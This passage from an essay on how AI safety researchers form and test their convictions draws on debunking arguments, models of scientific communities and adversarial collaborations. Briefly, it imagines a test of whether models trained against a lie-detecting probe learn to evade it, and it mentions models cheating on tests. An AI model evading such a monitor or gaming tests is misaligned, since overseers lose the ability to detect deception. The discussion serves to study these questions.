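3. If the hypothesis is true, the study gives a positive result with probability W, the laboratory's power. If it is false, the study still gives a positive result with probability α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e). At a given power, more effort means fewer false positives.
4. The laboratory publishes every positive result and no negative ones. Each paper earns one point.
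5. The computer picks ten laboratories at random and removes the oldest. It then picks ten more and copies the one with the most points. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change.

Smaldino and McElreath started every laboratory with power W = 0.8 and effort e = 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. At the same power, an effort of 15 gives a rate of 20%. The formulas give these results for 1,000 time steps.

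| | Careful laboratory (e = 75) | Careless laboratory (e = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 625 | 765 |
| True findings published | 50 | 61 |
| False findings published | 28 | 138 |
| Share of published findings that are false | 36% | 69% |

The careless laboratory publishes about two and a half times as many papers, so newcomers are more likely to inherit its methods. When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power fixed and let effort vary, average effort fell over many generations and the share of false findings rose.

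Checking other people's results slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In one version, a laboratory lost 100 points whenever someone failed to reproduce its finding, and effort still collapsed. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort eventually fell to its minimum. Some careless laboratories always escaped detection by luck, and these had the highest scores, so the computer kept copying them.

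The model shows only that this process could happen. For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the five decades despite complaints about low power. The result fits the model, but the cost of large studies could also explain it. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, found in a similar model that awarding grants by lottery among sufficiently rigorous proposals can slow the spread of poor methods.

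John Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob describes a similar process, with grants in place of papers. Smaldino and McElreath note that researchers who pursue complex questions may end up without jobs if shallower work produces more papers. But the model's designers can see exactly when a field goes wrong because they decide which hypotheses are true, and nobody has that information about safety agendas.

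### Which explanation fits the evidence on AI researchers

Almost all the evidence on AI researchers comes from people who answered questions only once. A few findings still favour one explanation over the other, either because of how people entered the sample or because they answered again later.

| Finding | Explanation it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers in Field's survey were more worried than other AI researchers | Selection, weakly | Most were at a fellowship that mainly attracts people who already think the risk is serious |
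| Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security gave high estimates | Selection | An organiser accepted that the guests were selected for such views |
| Half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect on their beliefs | Influence, weakly | The same people answered twice, but there was no comparison group |
| Fellows at MATS favour experimental work | Selection, partly | The programme scores applicants on research and technical skills |
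| Traits predicted some opinions in AE Studio's survey | Neither | The survey measured traits and opinions at the same time |
| Safety and ethics researchers mostly write with their own kind | Neither | People may choose similar co-authors or become similar by working together |
| Academic and industry researchers gave the same median risk of extinction | Neither | There is no gap to explain |

The last finding is consistent with employers influencing researchers' views. Suppose an AI company attracts people who put the risk at 15% on average, then reassures them until their average falls to 11%, the same as everyone else's. A survey would find no gap, even though both selection and influence had occurred.

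Individual histories show both selection and influence. Evan Hubinger was concerned before joining Anthropic, which points to selection, while Yoshua Bengio described influence when he admitted to motivated reasoning. Selection also happens when people leave. Jacob Coxon's resignation, for example, removed a worried person from Anthropic's staff.

Influence is a more plausible explanation for what people work on than for their risk estimates, because an employer can assign someone to a project. Field's reading experiment was too small to show whether arguments change researchers' opinions.

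Fellowships could easily collect much better evidence. If MATS asked every applicant for a risk estimate and repeated the question two years later, it could compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have started out much alike, so a later gap between their estimates would suggest influence. MATS would have to ask the question separately from the application and hide the answers from the selectors, or applicants would give the estimate they thought MATS wanted.

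## Whether explaining a conviction discredits it

William James wrote in *Pragmatism* (1907) that a philosopher's temperament "loads the evidence for him one way or the other". Yaden and Anderson found little sign of this in philosophers' Big Five scores. James's claim also raises the question of whether a conviction deserves less trust if temperament, training or an employer explains it, and no survey can answer that.

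Anyone who thinks that explaining a conviction discredits it is relying on a debunking argument, which treats the cause of a belief as a reason to doubt it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some factor explains why a person holds a view.
2. That factor has no bearing on whether the view is true.
3. A view with such an explanation deserves less confidence.
4. Therefore the person, and anyone who relies on them, should become less confident in the view.

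The conclusion concerns confidence, not truth. Someone who fears AI only because they are anxious by nature may still be right to fear it.

The first premise is a claim about causes, so it fails when a job and a view go together only through selection. A factor may also explain too little of the disagreement. Sulik and colleagues found such weak correlations between psychologists' traits and opinions that even completely discrediting one trait's influence would do little to settle the disputes.

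The second premise fails when the cause of a belief is also evidence for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy. The belief persists because White remembers that the baby's name is Owen, which is also a good reason to believe it. Similarly, a researcher who says, "I worry about deception because I spent two years watching models cheat on tests," explains the worry without discrediting it.

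### Oxford, Harvard and the third premise

The third premise is the hardest to assess. Its best-known test case comes from *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of the political philosopher G. A. Cohen's Gifford Lectures. In 1961 Cohen could have studied at Harvard or Oxford, and he chose Oxford mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate analytic truths, which are true by the meanings of their words alone ("All bachelors are unmarried"), from synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, denied that this distinction exists. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad.

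He later reflected that Oxford graduates of his generation mostly accepted the distinction, while Harvard graduates mostly rejected it. He couldn't believe this was a coincidence. It seemed that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction sound.

Cohen uses upbringing to explain why one person's beliefs differ from another's, without claiming that those beliefs are groundless. He imagines identical twins, separated at birth, who grow up as a devout Presbyterian and a devout Catholic. Each realises that she would probably hold her sister's faith if they had swapped homes. This realisation threatens only the beliefs they disagree about, so both can comfortably remain Christians. Meeting a long-lost triplet who was raised Jewish would threaten their Christianity too.

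Cohen built an argument from cases like these. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than its rival without good reason, and people lack good reason if they can't justifiably think their grounds are better than their opponents'. Many people, if they are honest, would admit that they hold their view because of their upbringing and not because they have better grounds. It seems to follow that a great many ordinary convictions are irrational. Cohen found the argument hard to fault, but he could not quite accept its conclusion and said he wasn't sure the argument was sound.

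A community's knowledge of the best case for its own view doesn't answer this worry, because another community may know an equally good case against it. Cohen had heard more sophisticated defences of the distinction at Oxford than he would have heard at Harvard, but he could be fairly sure that Harvard students had heard equally sophisticated attacks on it. An interpretability researcher who finds the theorists' objections shallow is in much the same position, unless they have studied those objections as closely as the theorists have.

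Cohen allows an exception. Someone brought up to believe that the earth is round may admit that they would have believed it was flat if flat-earthers had raised them. That needn't worry them, because their grounds are overwhelmingly better than a flat-earther's. The third premise is therefore false if it covers every belief that depends on upbringing.

### Where White and Vavova part

Cohen left the puzzle open. White argues that the influence of upbringing on a belief is not in itself a reason to doubt it, and that any reason for doubt comes from something else, mainly disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people who know the same arguments think he is wrong. White considers a variation in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it admitted would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry,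 but only because this is another form of disagreement.

Vavova (2016) disagrees in *Irrelevant Influences*. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would dissent, yet anyone who discovered the brainwashing would have a reason to doubt the belief. Vavova treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as two kinds of evidence that a person has made a mistake.

In her main example, volunteers in an experiment watch a short video and then read data on whether pet therapy helps chronically ill elderly patients. One volunteer finds the data compelling and buys their grandmother a puppy. The volunteer then learns by email that hidden cues in the video led half the group to find the data convincing, and that the experimenters can't say who was in which half.

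The new owner of the puppy should become less confident, and with a few assumptions we can calculate by how much. Suppose that the therapy was as likely to work as not before anyone saw the data, that uninfluenced readers judge the data correctly 90% of the time, and that readers influenced by the cues always conclude that the therapy works. A reader who concludes that it works should be 90% confident if they know they were uninfluenced, about 63% confident if there is a 50% chance that they saw the cues, and back at 50% if they certainly saw them. Even complete debunking removes only the support that the suspect reasoning provided, and gives no support to the opposite view.

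Vavova argues that, as a general rule, people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. "Independent" means that they must set aside the belief itself and the arguments for it. The volunteer therefore can't conclude that they were in the lucky half because pet therapy works and they believe it does.

White distrusts demands for independent support, because nobody can provide it for all their beliefs at once. People who had to prove their reliability before trusting their reasoning would end up doubting everything, so White thinks they must sometimes endorse that reasoning from within. Vavova agrees that requiring such proof would be excessive, and her rule requires people only to respond when they get evidence that they are unreliable. The volunteer has such evidence, but the experimenter, who merely can't rule out having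 seen hidden cues at some time, doesn't.

Under this rule, whether Cohen should lose confidence depends on what else he knew. If he thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well, the pattern among their graduates shows that one of them was leading students astray, and it could easily have been his own, so he should lose confidence. But Vavova also imagines that Quine was highly charismatic and that Oxford's A. J. Ayer was a bore. If Cohen had reason to believe this, he could suspect that the Harvard students were the ones following their teacher, and he could keep his view.

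Some philosophers reply that the same evidence can permit more than one rational conclusion. One person may prefer simple theories and another may prefer theories that explain a lot, without either being mistaken. This could describe the engineer and the mathematician who judge a lie-detecting probe by different standards. Vavova answers that people can still violate their own standards, for instance through wishful thinking, and that learning about an influence on their beliefs can reveal that they have done so.

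Vavova's account is the more useful of the two for AI safety, because it explains why some influences are more important than others and identifies the evidence that would matter. She acknowledges that it does not determine how far anyone should revise a belief in a particular case. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which discovering an influence gives someone a reason to investigate further but not enough reason to drop the belief. Many convictions about AI are probably gray cases.

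### Experts, employees and sceptics

Training often both distorts and improves a person's judgement. Suppose a security specialist and a layperson inspect the same 1,000 systems, of which 100 are dangerous. Years of hunting for faults have made the specialist suspicious, so they flag 95 of the dangerous systems but also 270 of the safe ones. The layperson flags 60 dangerous systems and 180 safe ones.

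| | Specialist | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged systems that are dangerous | 95 of 365 (26%) | 60 of 240 (25%) |
| Unflagged systems that are dangerous | 5 of 635 (0.8%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |

The specialist's reassurance is much stronger evidence than the layperson's, even though the specialist's warning is barely stronger. Anyone who dismissed the specialist as paranoid would lose that reassurance, which is the most valuable result of the training.

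An employee with shares and private evidence presents a similar difficulty. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model passed its unpublished safety tests. The employee has seen the results and would call the model safe after every pass, but also after 80% of failures, because owning shares affects how they interpret the results. An outsider who hears the employee call the model safe should put the chance of a pass at only about 56%. If the employee calls the model dangerous, on these assumptions it certainly failed. This is one reason to take notice when employees with equity say the risks are high, though they may have other motives that the example leaves out.

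The employee, however, has read results that outsiders haven't seen, which is an independent reason to trust their own judgement over an outsider's. Their finding those results reassuring doesn't give them another independent reason, because their shares may have affected that reaction.

Temperament, training and incentives may explain a researcher's view of AI risk, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous. Sceptics sometimes write as if only alarm needed explaining. They can point out that a worried researcher may be anxious by temperament, have met the arguments through friends, and have a salary that depends on the problem. The worried researcher can reply that the sceptic trained in a field that distrusts speculation, enjoys building models, and would find it painful to think the work harmful.

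Suppose the worried researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the sceptic puts it at 1%. Each accepts a 50% chance that their own reasoning on the subject is worthless, in which case they would fall back on a figure they both trust. If that figure is 5%, their new estimates are 22.5% and 3%. If it is 20%, they are 30% and 10.5%. The gap narrows in both cases, but the new estimates depend heavily on the fallback figure, and the debunking argument provides no way to choose it. The researchers have to return to the evidence about AI to do that.

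The sceptic's estimate of 1% is close to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, so becoming less confident means raising it. Self-doubt can therefore strengthen the case for precautions that take little money or effort, but it doesn't make the worried researcher right. The argument would favour one side only if independent evidence showed that the other side's influences were stronger or more misleading, as in Vavova's example of the charismatic Quine. The surveys of AI researchers don't provide such evidence.

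### How a field can gain from disagreement

A field may do better if its members disagree, even when nobody can tell whose conviction is distorted. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the old theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. If one experiment moved the odds from 51–49 for phlogiston to 51–49 against, perfectly rational chemists would all change sides at once. But the profession would be wasting its people, because nobody would be left to check whether the slightly less likely theory was true.

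In the 1920s and 1930s, for example, calculations seemed to prove that no force could move continents, which made Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift look hopeless. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing it anyway, and Wegener turned out to be right that the continents move. Kitcher thinks the profession was better off because they persisted, even if they were being unreasonable.

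Kitcher's simplest model concerns two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If n people use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance with unlimited people and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as people join. Each new person adds less to the chance than the one before.

Suppose 20 researchers can each work on approach A or B, only one of which can succeed. Let p be 50% for A and 30% for B, and let k be 0.1 for both. Everyone agrees that A is more promising, but the twentieth person to join A adds only 0.7 percentage points to its chance of success, while the first person to try B adds 2.9 to B's.

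| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 43.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 49.8% |
| 13 | 7 | 51.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 50.6% |
| 0 | 20 | 25.9% |

Kitcher's formula for the best number of researchers on A is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k, where N is the total number of researchers and p₁ and p₂ are the values of p for A and B. In this example it gives 12.6, so the best split is 13 on A and 7 on B. With five researchers, all should work on A.

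Selfish motives can bring a field close to the best split. Suppose whoever succeeds wins a prize, and everyone using the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. If all 20 researchers work on A, any one of them has a better chance of winning by moving to B. With these numbers, people stop moving when 16 work on A and 4 on B, and the field's chance of success is less than two percentage points below what the best split would give. Kitcher adds that perseverance, loyalty and political commitments could have a similar effect. If seven people stubbornly believed in B, the field would reach the best split even though all seven had misjudged the odds.

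This argument justifies having stubborn people in a field without showing that their beliefs are right. It also applies only to what people work on. A researcher could think one agenda more promising and still choose another because the first was crowded, though most people probably find it easier to spend years on an idea they believe in. Some decisions also can't be divided. Twenty researchers can split 13–7 between two agendas, but a company has to either release a model or hold it back.

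Kitcher also considers approaches that achieve little until enough people join. One person who leaves A for such an approach accomplishes almost nothing, so everyone may stay on A even though a split would be better. A laboratory director can overcome this by moving a whole group, and a funder could presumably do the same by paying for a new team.

The model relies on the strong assumptions that prize-seekers know how promising each approach is and how many people are working on it. According to *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a University of Pennsylvania page about Michael Weisberg's research, Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two key assumptions changed the model's behaviour qualitatively. Their alternative represented possible approaches as a landscape for scientists to explore. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* (2015), Alexander,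 Himmelreich and Thompson replied that this hadn't established the benefit of dividing the work either, and that deliberately seeking novelty isn't always the best strategy.

In his example, Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when they see it. This is especially doubtful for AI safety, because a method for aligning AI might appear to succeed on every model that researchers can test and still fail on a more capable one.

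### Agreeing too soon

Fields can also lose their variety because people learn from one another. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used computer simulations to study this. In models of this kind, each scientist repeatedly chooses between options, such as two medical treatments, without knowing which is better. They use whichever currently looks better, then update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Once everyone has abandoned an option, they get no new evidence about it.

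Sharing results can do harm. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 55%, and five doctors each try the new one on ten patients. If they pool their results, all five abandon the new treatment when fewer than half of the 50 patients recover, which happens about 20% of the time. If they don't share results, each abandons it when fewer than half of their own ten patients recover, which happens about 26% of the time. Each doctor is then more likely to abandon the better treatment, but the chance that all five do is only about 0.1%.

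Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but also takes longer to agree. In the isolated group of doctors, one or two would typically go back to the worse treatment, and their patients would do worse, while the other doctors gathered more evidence.

In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman showed that strong initial convictions can also protect a good option from early bad luck, because committed people keep testing it. But he found that limited communication and extreme beliefs together can keep a community divided indefinitely, so that it never settles on the better option. Concept Cartography's *transient diversity* quotes a passage saying that the two "are not independent virtues". A community's views have to stay varied long enough for a fair test and then converge.

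The historical evidence for harmful communication is weaker than the simulations might suggest. Philosophers often cite the case of peptic ulcers, which bacteria usually cause. On the standard account, a large study by the gastroenterologist Palmer found no bacteria in the stomach and persuaded everyone at once, so researchers dropped the bacterial explanation too early. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) argues that researchers had abandoned this explanation before Palmer published, and that other historical examples of harmful communication may be hard to find.

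*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) adds that the benefit of having fewer connections depends on the details of the model, and that real communities can rarely tell which model describes them. The benefit of temporary variety is much more consistent across models. Telling safety researchers to stop reading one another's work would therefore be rash, but it is reasonable to want several research agendas to continue after the first disappointing results.

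Neither Kitcher's nor Zollman's argument helps a field whose members all share the same conviction. A field can end up that way if every organisation hires people who were persuaded by the same book or course. Funding can have the same effect, and a few funders provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Suppose each funder pays only for whichever of two approaches it believes in, and has a 65% chance of preferring the first. If funders judge independently, ten of them will all choose the same approach only about 1% of the time, but two will do so about 55% of the time. If the ten take advice from the same few people, their judgments are not independent, and they may in effect choose as a single funder would.

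*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* suggests that funding bodies could deliberately spread researchers across topics. A funder that provides much of a field's money would then be useful, if it were willing to pay for work it expected to fail.

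## Adversarial collaboration and other safeguards in other sciences

A field that pursues several approaches eventually has to choose between them, and the people who know enough to design a decisive test usually have strong views about how it should come out. Psychologists, doctors and physicists have tried ways to keep those views from determining the results. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree on what each side predicts before they see the data.

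### The five steps

Suppose an engineer expects that a probe that detects a chatbot's lies will keep working as models improve, while a theorist expects that models will learn to evade it. They could proceed as follows.

1. They agree on a question narrow enough to answer. "Do probes work?" won't do. They might ask whether a probe that catches 95% of lies still catches 80% after further training that rewards the model for getting past it.
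2. Each writes down a prediction, and what they would conclude if it turned out to be wrong.
3. They design the test together. The theorist can reject a training run that is too short for evasion to develop, and the engineer can reject lies so subtle that people couldn't recognise them either.
4. A neutral party settles disputes and, ideally, collects and analyses the data.
5. They publish the result jointly, whatever it is, and add separate comments if they still disagree about what it means.

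The third step is probably the most valuable. A researcher working alone can unintentionally choose methods that favour their own view, but an opponent with a veto will object. Real collaborations often skip a step or two.

### A dispute about how to set goals

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez both studied how goals affect people's work, but their experiments gave conflicting results. According to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from SIOP, the professional society for organisational psychologists, Latham argued that helping to set a goal made little difference to people's commitment or performance. Erez argued that people perform better when they have discussed a goal in a group and accepted it. They decided to settle the matter by running joint experiments, with Edwin Locke as mediator, and each began by reviewing the other's studies.

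They published four experiments in 1988, which showed that the earlier results had conflicted mainly because the experimenters assigned goals differently. Erez's stated the goal curtly, whereas Latham's explained the reason for it and sounded encouraging. People given a curt order did worse than people who had helped to set the goal, but people given an explanation did about as well as those who had helped. Both sets of earlier results were sound, but Erez and Latham had compared participation with different kinds of order.

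This would have been hard to discover from the published papers, which seldom describe an experimenter's manner in much detail. It also helped that the mediator, Locke, knew the subject. He had written a book on goal setting with Latham a few years earlier, but Erez trusted him enough to go ahead.

### Income and happiness

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that average happiness rose with income but levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well beyond $200,000. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers (2023) tried to reconcile the two results. Mellers acted as facilitator, and Deaton did not take part.

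The two original studies measured happiness differently. Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to a survey with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether people had felt worried or smiled a lot. Killingsworth prompted 33,391 employed Americans on their phones to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale, typically three times a day for several weeks.

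The two sides agreed that Killingsworth's measure was better and that the levelling off was a real pattern, which good data should reproduce. They hypothesized that it occurred only among unhappy people. To test this in Killingsworth's data, they compared people at the same point in the happiness ranking of each income group, such as those happier than only 15% of people with similar incomes. They then measured how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income below and above $100,000, roughly the old threshold adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 counts the same as one from $100,000 to $200,000.

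| Position in the happiness ranking | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (very unhappy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th percentile | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Above $100,000, more income made little difference to the unhappiest 15–20% of people. Happiness kept rising for everyone else, and at the 85th percentile it rose faster than it did below $100,000.

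Kahneman and Deaton had missed this because they asked yes-or-no questions. Someone who is content and someone who is overjoyed will both say they smiled a lot yesterday. People with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum on the positive questions, which left little room to detect further improvement. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the questions to a test for dementia, which identifies people with severe problems but can't rank healthy people by intelligence. Killingsworth's mistake had been to look only at averages, which hid the opposite bends at the two ends of the ranking.

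This adversarial collaboration was looser than the five steps describe. The team collected no new data and used data that one member had already analysed. The team admits that its argument developed over a long time and many versions, and that the close match between the two studies was lucky.

The choice of $100,000 also affected the result. In a reply, Bennedsen (2024) estimated the best-fitting threshold from the same data and found that it lay between $175,000 and $250,000. With a threshold of $200,000, happiness was flat above that income at every level of the ranking, including among the happiest people.

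Bennedsen's result is not conclusive either. Only about 9% of the sample, some 3,000 people, had incomes above $200,000. Killingsworth and colleagues gave everyone in an income band the same value, so these people fall at just three points: $250,000, $400,000 and $625,000. The next value down is $175,000, so the data can't locate the threshold more precisely. Searching for the best-fitting bend also tends to make a bend look clearer than it is. The collaboration explained why two famous studies disagreed, but did not settle how happiness changes at high incomes. The disputed effect is small in any case, since income and average happiness correlated at only 0.09 in these data.

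### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium attempted a much more ambitious test, reported in Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when a network in the brain broadcasts it widely. This network relies heavily on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its supporters expect the relevant network to be mainly at the back of the brain.

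The consortium showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. It recorded brain activity with fMRI scanners in 120 people, magnetic sensors in 102, and electrodes inside the skulls of 34 patients. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on three predictions and on what would count as passing or failing each.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
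|---|---|---|
| Where can a computer read what a person sees? | Type of picture and the direction it faced were both readable at the back of the brain, as predicted | Type of picture was readable in the prefrontal cortex, but the direction mostly was not |
| How does the brain maintain the experience? | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the picture, in 25 of 657 electrodes | None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end |
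| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back synchronised only briefly, not throughout the experience | The measure chosen in advance found no predicted link with the prefrontal cortex, but a second measure did |

The missing burst at the end of each picture is the most serious problem for workspace theory. Poor equipment can't easily explain it, because the same analysis found the start-and-end pattern in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. The lack of lasting synchrony is a comparable problem for integrated information theory, whose supporters think the connections within the network determine an experience.

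The team took unusual care to limit bias. It refined its methods on a third of the data and kept the other two-thirds for the final test. It also kept the theories' supporters away from data collection and analysis, though not completely. ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, the consortium's history of the project, lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of integrated information theory and a principal investigator at a site that recorded from patients. Other people ran the main analyses.

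The public quarrel began before the paper came out. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with a theory of his own, reviewed it for *Nature* in July 2023 and objected that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 people according to The New York Times (2025), that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Klincewicz and Cheng (2025), writing with other members of the group, argued in the commentary *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. The theory's supporters replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

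The critics are partly right. The experiment tested where each theory locates consciousness in the brain, not the mathematics or computation at its core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists could respond to bad results by revising the location and keeping the core. Joel Snyder, another critic, pointed out that other theories could have produced the same predictions, so success would not have singled out either of the two being tested.

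Both camps have interpreted the results in their own favour. Supporters of integrated information theory concluded that the data backed their overall claim about the back of the brain, though not their prediction about synchrony. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper on how to measure consciousness, notes that supporters of workspace theory have also published their own reading, and that the consortium declined to declare a winner. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice. Its co-authors include Giulio Tononi, who developed integrated information theory.

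### Choosing a measure that nobody objects to

Political psychologists have long argued about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, whether both sides are equally rigid, or whether rigidity is greatest at the two extremes. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each view. A moderator who had not taken a side analysed the data.

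The team first had to decide how to measure rigidity. The collaborators listed 44 measures from earlier research, and each rated every measure for quality and for hidden political content. They discarded any that even one of them considered flawed, which left only a measure of how much people change their beliefs when they see evidence.

Across two studies, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of political claims from 0 to 100, read evidence for each claim, then rated the claim again. The claims came in matched pairs. For example, some people saw the claim that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others saw the claim that state economies do better under Republican governors.

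Liberals raised their ratings by 20.4 points on average in the first study and conservatives by 17.7. In the second study the figures were 14.7 and 12.8. The gaps between the two groups were only about a tenth of a standard deviation. People whose general political views were one standard deviation more extreme than average moved slightly less, by about 1.4 points in the first study and 1.2 in the second.

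Everyone accepted the test, but they hadn't agreed beforehand on how large an effect would matter. The difference was statistically significant but close to zero, so people who believe conservatives are more rigid and people who believe in symmetry can both cite it. Bowes and colleagues deliberately left the criteria open because they considered any exact cut-off arbitrary and wanted to interpret the results together. They did agree that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and this kind of rigidity are probably unjustified. Their consensus doesn't cover the 43 rejected measures, on which much of the earlier literature relied.

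Language models may help the early steps of an adversarial collaboration take less work. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, used them on a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted the rival claims from published papers, identified the main disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined. Two preregistered experiments found that people overestimated more when the on-screen minority was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps differed less in their confidence in the main hypotheses.

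Mellers and colleagues had no comparison group of adversarial collaborations without AI, so the study doesn't show that the models improved anything. They suggest that an AI tool can make the process seem fairer by acting as an impartial observer. In a dispute about AI safety, whether it seemed impartial would depend on whose model it was, since a critic of an AI company might reasonably object if the company's own chatbot summarised the disagreement.

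### Evidence, minds and fields

A collaboration can produce good evidence without persuading the people who designed it, and it can persuade them without affecting anyone else.

| Dispute | Did the evidence improve? | Did the participants change their minds? | Did the field change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting, 1988 | Yes, four new experiments found the main cause | Yes, both accepted the explanation | Probably, since later reviews adopted it |
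| Income and happiness, 2023 | Partly, through a new analysis of old data | Yes, each gave up part of an earlier claim | Only partly |
| Consciousness, 2025 | Yes, with a large public dataset and several failed predictions | Little sign of it | Little sign of it |
| Ideology and rigidity, 2025 | Yes, for one measure | Unclear | Too early to tell |
| Minority faces, 2026 | Yes, two new experiments | Yes, their confidence converged | Too early to tell |

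The last column is the least certain, because nobody surveyed these fields before and after the collaborations. For goal setting, Locke and Latham themselves wrote the best-known later reviews. For income, *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries, still calls it the "common view" that income matters mainly for how people judge their lives rather than how they feel.

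In the two clearest changes of mind, over goals and over income, the explanation let each side keep its original data and give up only part of its interpretation. Supporters of a theory of consciousness would have had to give up much more. Lucia Melloni, one of Cogitate's leaders, told the *Times* that scientists "are not incentivized to kill our own ideas". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who admired the project, said the most anyone can hope for is that "other people may change their minds".

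The published record probably makes the method look better than it is. Opponents who can't agree on a design have nothing to publish, and people willing to work with an opponent may be easier to persuade than those who refuse. The same enthusiasts also appear repeatedly. Mellers worked on an adversarial collaboration with Kahneman in 2001 and later helped lead two of the five cases here.

### Committing to a plan before the results

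Researchers can also restrain their own bias without an opponent. A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews and provisionally accepts before the authors know the results. The authors can't choose their hypothesis afterwards, and the journal can't reject the paper because the results are uninteresting. Cogitate published its methods this way in Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, four months before it presented its results.

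In 2021, Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

If the two groups had tested equally promising hypotheses, and unpublished failures explained the whole gap, psychologists would have had to leave about 54 of every 56 failures unpublished. The true share is probably lower, because some researchers turn a failure into a success in ordinary papers by changing the analysis or the hypothesis. Researchers may also choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and more than half of the 71 registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies. But even among those that tested new ideas, only half supported the first hypothesis.

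Researchers running clinical trials in the United States made a similar change around 2000, when they began to register trials publicly and name the main outcome in advance. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

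A comparison of two periods can't prove that registration caused the drop. Standard treatment for heart disease had also improved, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. But Kaplan and Irvin found that about half of the later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. Without registration, researchers could have presented that outcome as the main one, and the success rate would have looked much as it did before 2000.

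Registration helps only if someone checks the published paper against the plan. It also doesn't prevent a plan from favouring one answer. For example, a company can follow the rules and still register a trial that compares its new drug with a weak competing drug.

### Hiding the answer from the analysts

Physicists often look for errors until a measurement agrees with what they expected, and then stop looking. Blind analysis prevents this by hiding the result. In one version, somebody adds a secret number to the data, and the analysts remove it only after they have settled which data to discard and which corrections to make.

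A team at Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The team timed its experiment with a clock whose exact rate it didn't know. Two physicists outside the team had set the clock and kept its rate secret. Until the team revealed the rate in 2021, nobody working on the analysis could tell whether the result agreed with theory.

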